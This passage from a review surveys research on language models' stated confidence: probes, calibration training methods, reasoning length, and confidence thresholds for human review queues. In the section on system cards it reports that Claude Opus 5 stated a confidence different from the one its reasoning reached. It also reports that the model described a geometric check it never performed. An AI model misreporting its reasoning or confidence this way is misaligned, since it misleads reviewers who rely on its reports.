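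This gap could appear even if stated confidence does measure correctness. Suppose a model honestly reports an imprecise estimate of its chance of being right, and withdraws every answer it rates below 60%. The estimate would predict its withdrawals perfectly but its errors only roughly, because some answers rated 80% would be wrong and some rated 40% would be right.

The stronger evidence is therefore Kumaran's earlier result that the part of stated confidence not shared with token probability predicts withdrawals but not correctness. If token probability captures most of the evidence for an answer, an honest estimate with random errors wouldn't produce that result. In several combinations, answers were even slightly more often right when this part was lower.

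He found a similar split inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe of the activations just after the model's answer, before any mention of withdrawing it, had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withdraw it. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

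Steering experiments suggest that this state affects the decision to withdraw an answer. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withdraw more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because it withdrew only about 15% of its answers without steering.

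The probe's readings also fell into two groups, which closely matched the answers the model later kept and those it withdrew. The groups' averages were about three standard deviations apart. This gap may be somewhat inflated, since a probe trained to separate two groups tends to exaggerate the distance between them, and an AUROC of 0.94 would normally correspond to about 2.2 standard deviations. Even so, whether the model would keep an answer seems to have been largely determined before anyone asked.

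If so, Gemma 4's decisions may depend fairly sharply on its internal state, even if they seem to change gradually with token probability. That wouldn't help a user much, because the state is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. The same state might also help explain why models report so few levels of confidence, since a report that mainly reflects whether the model would keep its answer needs little more than two. Kumaran didn't test this idea, and it would be wrong if small differences in stated confidence, such as 90 against 95, matched real differences in accuracy among the answers a model keeps.

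## What training changes

Training might correct the average level of a model's confidence reports, make them rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, add distinct confidence levels at which a threshold can be set, or tie the reports to the model's internal probability. Recalibration can already correct the average level without changing the model, so training has most to offer on the other three.

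Most methods use fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as answers with a suitable confidence attached. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They fine-tuned a copy of each model and used a probe on the copy's activations to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The copy could no longer answer questions, so this produced a separate confidence model rather than a chatbot that states its confidence.

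The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number, since probes often beat stated confidence even in untrained models.

The trained confidence did not always follow accuracy most closely. Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

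consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

| Qwen3.5-9B tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

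Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency on questions about science or medicine. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the prediction followed consistency.

This leaves consistent errors undetected. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, for a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is right, the model's accuracy on that question is 97%. If the favoured option is a popular misconception, the model's accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is still 0.88. A report that follows consistency gives both answers the same high confidence. If 15 out of 100 such questions involve misconceptions, recalibration can lower all the reports to about 83%, but no threshold can pick out the 15. Sampling more answers won't help, because the model will nearly always repeat its mistake.

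Yax and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, on the medical questions, even though it scored far lower on many of them because it consistently chose the same wrong option.

The paper describes tracking consistency as a first-person form of self-knowledge, because the model reads something about its own state. A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency, so it wasn't simply reading finished output probabilities. But the paper doesn't test whether a different model could learn to predict the same consistency from the question, a test that a claim of privileged access would need.

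### Fine-tuning on repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence as a number with each answer. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right, and used this accuracy as the target. They added noise to the targets so that the models would not memorise a few fixed values.

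The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three sets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA, not in training | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
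| MetaMedQA (medicine), not in training | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), not in training | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The stated confidence values also became more varied. Accuracy hardly changed, so the better ranking came from better confidence reports. Ranking improved less on new subjects, and the improvement on LegalBench could be due to chance. Calibration on TruthfulQA appeared to get worse.

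Steyvers and colleagues also used a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. After training on comparisons alone, the AUROC of stated confidence on the three new sets was 0.63, 0.69 and 0.58, no better than before, and training on stated confidence alone did not improve the comparisons. If the model had learned to read a single internal confidence, training on either task should have helped with the other, so it seems to have learned mainly how to produce one kind of response. Training on both tasks gave AUROCs of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, slightly better than training on stated confidence alone.

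### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, publicly filing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Counting right answers requires an answer key, so this target measures success more than consistency, and ten identical wrong answers would get a target of 5%.

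The training plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it errors. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped at that point under its pre-registered rules.

Cacioli traced the failure to the filter. Of the questions it kept, 87% had a target of 95%, so Gemma could do well in training by always outputting 95%. A second version used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so training on the format alone doesn't explain the improvement.

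The retrained model used almost only two values, and both were too extreme.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

A fix devised after the original plan failed deserves less weight than a success under that plan, because a researcher who keeps changing the method can stop at the first version that works. The second version was also tested on the same 1,000 questions that had exposed the first version's failure, with one model and one training run. But the explanation is simple, the improvement is large, and the shuffled control rules out an obvious alternative. It is reasonable to believe that confidence training needs examples of low confidence, especially since other studies support this, but the exact AUROC needs replication. Accuracy also stayed about 7.5 points below its original level, so the training changed Gemma's answers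 as well as its confidence reports.

Gemma may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to read its own state. The best probe of the model before retraining still ranked answers better than the retrained model's reports did.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

The penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests can also serve as a reward in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this directly with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems:

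1. Draw a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each problem.
2. State the threshold and the scoring rule in the prompt.
3. Let the model answer or say that it doesn't know.
4. Use the rule's score as the reward, with its penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer.

This failed. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. Their average over all thresholds is infinite, so training would have strongly favored abstaining until the model learned to use the threshold.

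The second version removed the threshold t from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and its reward is the score a separate system would earn by applying a threshold to q, averaged over all possible thresholds. To keep the points finite, Wu and colleagues rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If the true chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it still beats abstaining exactly when p is above t.

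The system answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

The expected reward is therefore

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. If a model raises its stated confidence from 70% to 71%, the only effect is that it now answers instead of abstaining at thresholds between those values. This raises its expected score if the true chance is above those thresholds and lowers it if the true chance is below them, so the model does best by stating the true chance. With a true chance of 70%, it scores an average of 0.49 by saying 70% and 0.43 by saying 95%. The p² term also rewards it for getting more answers right.

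Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Average confidence on right answers ÷ average on wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 1.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 36% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 1.1 |
| After training with the averaged reward | 40% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 2.2 |
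| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 1.2 |

The last column restates the paper's main measure, the logarithm of how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. When thresholds are evenly spread, the share of them at which a system answers equals its stated confidence, so the improvement equals the ratio in the table (assuming natural logarithms). The paper's headline comparison is between 0.806, for a variant that rates each step of a solution, and 0.207, for GPT-5.

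The small model gained more from abstaining, but GPT-5 still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with the small model's 1.5. Comparing AUROCs also somewhat favours the small model, because for it the problems range from manageable to hopeless, which makes them easier to tell apart. A comparison with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer, and it shows a large improvement in both ranking and calibration.

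In the variant that rates each step, the ratings have to be combined into one overall confidence, because the training data show only whether the final answer is right. If they are multiplied, ten steps at 80% give 11% overall, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though each step is rated fairly likely to be right. Using the lowest rating instead forces the model to mark at least one step as doubtful when the overall confidence should be low. This worked better at the level of steps, with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training.

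The researchers then tested the averaged-reward model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without further training. It got only 6% right. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so some of its skill at ranking carried over from mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which still implies an average stated confidence of about 50%. The paper calls this on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, but it is close only to Gemini's 0.451, since Grok-4's error was much lower at 0.307.

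### Why reports stay on a few values

The averaged reward equals 1 point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. An earlier method, RLCR, uses the same formula, and Wang and colleagues examined which confidence values Qwen3-8B used during RLCR training. Calibration error fell, but the model kept choosing among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

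Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards each value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, and the model outputs 95% on 98% of occasions and 40% on the other 2%. The push towards 40% is then about 13 times weaker than if the model used the two values equally often.

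Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, which addresses the same shortage of low targets that made Cacioli's first attempt fail. The model learns to copy the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers.

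| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Fine-tuning alone corrected much of the overconfidence outside mathematics but made the ranking worse there. Adding CalibSFT also improved ranking and calibration for all four other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried.

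They repeated the combined training with four confidence scales, which gives a rare indication of how many levels a trained model can use.

| Scale | Levels available | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 3 | 0.796 | 0.677 | 0.159 |
| 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.141 |
| Probabilities in steps of 5 points | 21 | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.121 |
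| Probabilities in steps of 1 point | 101 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.086 |

Ranking improved up to 21 levels, but going from 21 to 101 added almost nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute the finest scale's lower calibration error to its precision. But rounding to the nearest five points changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, and the last two rows differ by 3.5, so at least part of that difference must come from differences between the training runs.

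### Training reports to match internal confidence

The methods so far judge a confidence report by whether the answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google instead trained models mainly for faithfulness, which means that reported confidence matches internal confidence. Each model wrote a confidence score after every sentence. The researchers estimated its internal confidence from how consistently other samples agreed with the sentence, and rewarded scores close to that estimate. Smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and format were meant to stop the model from sacrificing these.

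The metacognitive feedback is an extra step. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, and the researchers compare this with the true share. For responses that are more faithful than average, they multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

If the true share is 80%, the multiplier is 1.99 when the model predicts 90% and still 1.75 when it predicts 30%. Any response with above-average faithfulness therefore gets much of the boost, regardless of how well the model judged itself. This extra weight could explain part of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

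Reinforcement learning trains only the numerical scores, which a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, can then rewrite as phrases such as "probably". Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets that included science, mathematics and long answers. Nine of the ten were not used in training. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting in words |
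|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With specialised prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The paper's largest reported gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 63%, for Qwen, while Llama gained 9%. Ordinary training raised Qwen's score to 0.75 on PopQA but left it at 0.20 on one of the new datasets. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets.

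Liu and colleagues trained on the questions for which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they picked training questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

This is the strongest evidence here that training can bring stated confidence closer to an internal probability, and the result on new datasets makes simple memorisation unlikely. The researchers didn't compare the model with an outside observer or alter its internal state, so the result doesn't show how the model does this. Faithfulness also shares the limitation that Yax and colleagues found. If a model repeats a false sentence in every sample, a faithful score for that sentence is close to 100%.

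### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models can write more or less text about a problem before answering. Podolak and Verma found that longer reasoning made DeepSeek's stated confidence much better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. The effect on its average level of confidence looks less favourable. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model, all released by early 2025. More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Asking the models to look for flaws in their reasoning in a second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

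Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer the explanation that a model commits to an answer early and uses the rest of its reasoning to build a case for it. Their experiment gives little support for this. It used 47 trick questions, and only one model, with 8 billion parameters, completed it at several reasoning lengths. That model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every length. This contradicts the 0.015 figure, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

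Newer models give mixed results. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. The later report was often better, though the two reports differed little on trivia. But on logic problems, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. This before-and-after comparison also doesn't measure how longer reasoning differs from shorter reasoning.

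Models that express more doubt don't necessarily have more accurate confidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 chains of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them admit uncertainty more often, but these admissions often had no relationship with being right, or a negative one. A chain's length can also indicate difficulty, since models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what a filter based on token confidence detects is the length of the chain.

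Training may affect calibration more than reasoning length does. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to report its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first report is trained to match how often the model solves the problem, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right. The method improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that their combined training had a lower calibration error than RLCR alone at every reasoning length they tested on a 2026 mathematics competition. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the error was 0.110, compared with 0.227 for RLCR alone.

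### The methods compared

None of these studies measured all four kinds of improvement. "Not measured" in the table means the main results give no figure for that kind.

| Method | Average level | Ranking | Usable levels | Tie to internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict accuracy (Yax and colleagues) | Not measured | Better than untrained stated confidence, by correlation | Not measured | Follows consistency on unfamiliar questions |
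| Fine-tuning on sample agreement (Steyvers and colleagues) | Corrected on familiar subjects, mixed on new ones | Improved, less on new subjects | More varied values, number not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning Gemma on its success rate, after the rescue (*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*) | Corrected overall, but both values too extreme | Improved | Two | Not measured |
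| Reinforcement learning with the averaged reward (Wu and colleagues) | Much better in mathematics, still far too high on obscure facts | Improved, partly carried over to facts | Not measured; a few high values with the same reward in Wang and colleagues' test | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues) | Improved | Improved | Gains up to about 21 available levels | Not measured |
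| Metacognitive feedback (Liu and colleagues) | Not measured for stated confidence | Not measured | Not measured | Much closer match, including on new tasks |
| Longer reasoning (several studies) | Often more overconfident, but mixed | Mixed | Not measured | Not measured |

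## Confidence thresholds in deployed systems and human oversight

Organisations that automate decisions with a language model often have people check the cases the model is least sure about. If the model reports only a few levels of confidence, there may be no threshold that sends people the number of cases they have time for.

### A review queue with ties

Suppose a model decides 10,000 insurance claims a week and reviewers can check 1,500 of them. The figures below are invented, although the share of claims at the most common confidence level, 58%, matches the median that Sun and colleagues found.

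| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,800 | 290 | 5% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| 85% | 1,200 | 300 | 25% |
| Below 85% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

If the system sends reviewers every claim below 85%, they get 1,000 claims and a third of their time goes unused. If it sends every claim below 90%, they get 2,200, which is 700 more than they can review. Any other threshold between 85% and 90% produces one of the same two queues.

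The system can send reviewers the 1,000 claims it is least confident about and fill the other 500 places from the 1,200 claims tied at 85%, but the result depends on how it picks those 500. The table assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

| How the system fills the other 500 places | Errors caught | Error rate among unreviewed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them empty | 400 | 9.9% |
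| Picks at random from the tie | 525 | 9.0% |
| Uses a second signal that finds claims with a 35% error rate | 575 | 8.4% |
| Uses a perfect signal | 700 | 6.9% |

Random choice catches 125 more errors and needs no extra information. It also gives a fair estimate of the error rate at 85%, which picking the oldest claims first might not.

A second signal has to be fairly good to justify the extra work. Token probability takes the least, since it comes with the original answer. Sun and colleagues recommend using it, with recalibration, wherever the provider shows it, though only two of their nine models did. The value of the claim could also serve as the second signal, because checking the largest claims among those tied on confidence protects the most money, even if they are no more likely to be wrong.

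Asking ten reworded questions about every claim would take 100,000 calls a week. Limiting them to the tied claims would take 12,000. Sun and colleagues combined the replies to ten rewordings using weights learned from labelled cases. This ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in 9 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, but was no better on average. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, simple averaging of the replies scored 0.587, compared with 0.945 for the learned weights. Random guessing would have scored over 0.6.

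Extra questions can also break a tie between confidence scores without improving decisions. GPT-4o-mini gave two sentence pairs the same 85% probability that the second sentence did not follow from the first. A score built from ten narrower questions cut the probability to 9% for one pair and 13% for the other, which corrected an error on the first pair and created one on the second.

Sun and colleagues suggest querying a model repeatedly if it is right less than about 85% of the time. Above about 90%, they would keep the single stated confidence unless the operator needs finer control over the threshold. These cutoffs are based on their own data, and the hypothetical claims model, at 87% accuracy, falls between them.

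### "At least 95" and "above 95"

When a system reports the same confidence for many answers, a small change in a threshold's wording can decide whether all of them are automated or sent to people. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of exactly 95 on 42% of test questions. On 10,000 similar questions, a system that automates answers at "at least 95" would handle about 4,200 answers that a system using "above 95" would send to people. About 15% of GPT-5.2's answers at that level were wrong, so the wording would determine whether about 630 errors reached a reviewer.

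A policy that requires "95% confidence" leaves unclear whether a score of exactly 95% passes, and the programmer who implements it may not realise there is a choice to make. With a finely graded score, this ambiguity would affect very few cases.

The rule also has to specify which outcome the confidence refers to. If a moderation model labels a post "harmless" with 95% confidence, the probability that the post is harmful is 5%. A system that removes every post with a score above 90% would delete this one unless it first converted the confidence into a probability of harm. Sun and colleagues recommend always making this conversion.

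A model can settle on one number in its reasoning and then report another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a training task in which the model scored how likely some code was to compile. Its reasoning repeatedly arrived at 0.85, but it then answered 0.82 without explanation. If the threshold were 0.85, that change would reverse the decision. Anthropic found few such cases, mostly in tasks that involved estimating or reading figures from charts.

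### When the model changes

A threshold works only for the pattern of confidence reports that the operator tested. Suppose the insurer hires more staff to review every claim on which the system reports less than 90% confidence. The developer then releases a new version that makes the same decisions but states its confidence differently.

| Reports from the new version | Claims below 90% | Errors that reach reviewers |
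|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,200 | 700 |
| Five points higher | 1,000 | 400 |
| Five points lower | 4,200 | 1,000 |

In the second row, 300 more errors go through unchecked each week, but the queue shrinks by more than half, which might look like an improvement. In the third row, the queue nearly doubles.

Shifts of this size are plausible. In Dai and Wang's tests, the most common reported confidence was 95 for Qwen3-235B and 100 for the smaller Qwen3-30B. A rule that automates only answers reported at 100 would exclude answers at the larger model's most common score and accept those at the smaller model's. Yet only 71% of the smaller model's answers at 100 were correct. These models differ in size and are not successive versions, but an operator who switches to a cheaper model would face the same problem.

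A model's name doesn't always identify a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures at launch. An operator should therefore record the exact version used to set a threshold, where the provider allows it, and test any new version on the same labelled cases before switching.

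Another option is to set the threshold by rank, for example by reviewing the least confident 15% of claims. This keeps the review queue the same size if all the reported confidence levels rise or fall together. It doesn't keep the error rate the same, and it still needs a way to break ties.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some evidence on newer models comes from tests that let them decline to answer, such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of factual questions in areas like law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is low for most work that needs human oversight.

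When the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Models with similar net scores can have very different operating points. The published figures for two leading models are enough to estimate how often each was wrong, ignoring partly correct answers.

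| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Errors among the answers given | 7% | 24% |
| Score if an error lost 3 points | 45 | 2 |
| Score if an error lost 9 points | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much more selective about when to answer. The last two rows assume that the models would give the same answers under a harsher penalty. If they became more cautious, Fable's scores would be less extreme, although earlier experiments found that many models barely react to penalties.

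Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right. This rate can be misleading on its own. In the invented example below, a new version of a model answers more questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 18 | 20 |
| Declined | 32 | 20 |
| Net score | 32 | 40 |
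| Hallucination rate | 36% | 50% |
| Errors among the answers given | 26% | 25% |

The hallucination rate rises by 14 points, mostly because the new version declines fewer questions and gets more right. Someone who reads only the answers would find them about as reliable as before.

Claude Opus 5 may be a real case of this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, while its net score improved by 7. Anthropic ran the public part of the benchmark and also found that Opus 5 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An operator who relied on Opus 4.8 to decline questions it was unsure about would need to check whether Opus 5 declined enough of them.

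Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar shift. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and wrong answers, but its net score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about the same. If its knowledge hadn't changed, about half of the extra answers must have been right. Those answers don't change the score when a right answer gains one point and an error loses one. If an error lost three, five right and five wrong answers would lower the total by ten points.

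### Error rates and overconfidence in system cards

Developers also report how often their models make factual errors in ordinary use. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access check the responses for errors. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. But an average error rate doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

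Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes a test called "overconfidence", which measures only whether the model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool instead of guessing the syntax. Opus 5 scored almost perfectly, but people who tried it before release complained that it made overconfident claims, which it often later withdrew.

Anthropic's review of about 1.5 million training episodes found the same tendency. The clearest problem was final answers that sounded more certain than the model's reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. In one cube-folding puzzle, the model settled on option B in its reasoning because B seemed to be the usual answer to such puzzles. Its reply gave B without qualification and described a geometric check that didn't appear in the reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the reply would have had no reason to doubt it.

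Anthropic plans to develop new measures of overconfidence. The most useful measure for setting a threshold would be how often answers at each level of stated confidence are correct on tasks similar to the operator's own.

### Long tasks and the top of the scale

A whole-number percentage cannot express 99.9% confidence. The nearest options are 99%, which implies 100 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 10, and 100%, which implies none.

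The difference is especially important for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If a task has n independent steps, each with probability p of success, and any failure ruins the task, the probability of completing it is p^n.

| Probability of success at each step | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Rounding also matters more as tasks get longer. If a model rounds its confidence in each step to the nearest five points, a report of 95% could mean anything from 92.5% to 97.5%. Over 20 steps, the probability of completing the task could then be anywhere from 21% to 60%. A report of 100% could mean anything from 97.5% upwards, so the probability of completing the same task could be as low as 60%.

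The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every later step wrong, while an agent that runs tests can find a mistake and fix it. Multiplying the agent's stated confidence in each step is therefore a poor way to predict whether the task will succeed. Measuring how often the agent completes whole tasks of that kind is better.

If every step has a confidence of 95%, a supervisor also can't use the reports to choose which steps to check. Under the simple model, having a person correct any five of the 20 steps raises the probability of success from 36% to 46%. It then makes sense to check the steps that would do the most harm if they went wrong, such as deleting data or sending a payment.

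Sun and colleagues found that asking for more decimal places made the ranking worse. A claim of 99.9% is also even harder to verify than one of 99%. Showing with 95% statistical confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 test cases, even if the model made no mistakes.

### A test on banking messages

A small company test shows how these limits can affect the routing of customer messages. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) describes a test in which Jev, a model made by TypeSafe, had to sort public messages to a bank into 77 categories. Islam works for Verne, a separate engineering firm that promotes its services on the same website, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. Jev is built for decisions and returns a probability for each option, so its figures are not quite the same as a chatbot's stated confidence.

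| Jev's confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| All messages | 88.1% average confidence, 79.5% right |
| 100% | 41% of messages, 97.5% right |
| 60% to 70% | 44% right |

Islam estimates that the bank could automate answers to 58% to 60% of the messages if it required 95% of those answers to be right. No threshold on this score could achieve 99%, because even the strictest one, which accepts only answers scored at 100%, let through answers that were wrong 2.5% of the time.

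In 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly zero. Islam concludes that no threshold can recover these cases. A threshold can't make Jev choose the right category, but it can still send the message to a person. Wrong answers at 100% confidence made up only about 1% of all messages, so most of the 6.2% must have had lower confidence.

Jev's calibration varied with the task. Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das, which found that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough when it answered questions about police reports of car crashes in Texas. In another test, Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose the same face every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. A threshold that works for banking messages may therefore not work for crash reports.

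There is little field evidence from working review queues. Islam used public messages with known answers, and Sun and colleagues used standard test questions. Neither study followed a live service in medicine, content moderation or customer support, where reviewers miss errors and the mix of cases changes. A field trial would need to count the errors that remained in both reviewed and unreviewed cases. It would also need to test whether showing reviewers the model's confidence makes them check its answers less carefully.

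### Using self-reports and checking them

The main argument for using stated confidence is that it takes only one call to the model and doesn't require token probabilities or activations, which many providers withhold. Even a scale with a few confidence levels can separate groups of cases with very different error rates. In the invented claims queue, the 1,000 claims with the lowest stated confidence contain 31% of the errors, so reviewing them catches about three times as many errors as reviewing 1,000 claims at random.

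The argument for measuring confidence from outside the model is that operators can't tell its error rate from the confidence it reports, so they have to find that rate by recalibrating on past cases. A separate predictor trained on past results, like the one Xiao and colleagues built, may also rank the answers better. Both approaches need cases with known answers, and those cases have to stay relevant as the work changes.

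The two approaches work well together. The operator can use stated confidence to sort the cases, set the threshold from measured accuracy, and keep checking a random sample of the automated cases. Without that sample, the operator would miss errors the model makes with high confidence, because no one would review those cases.

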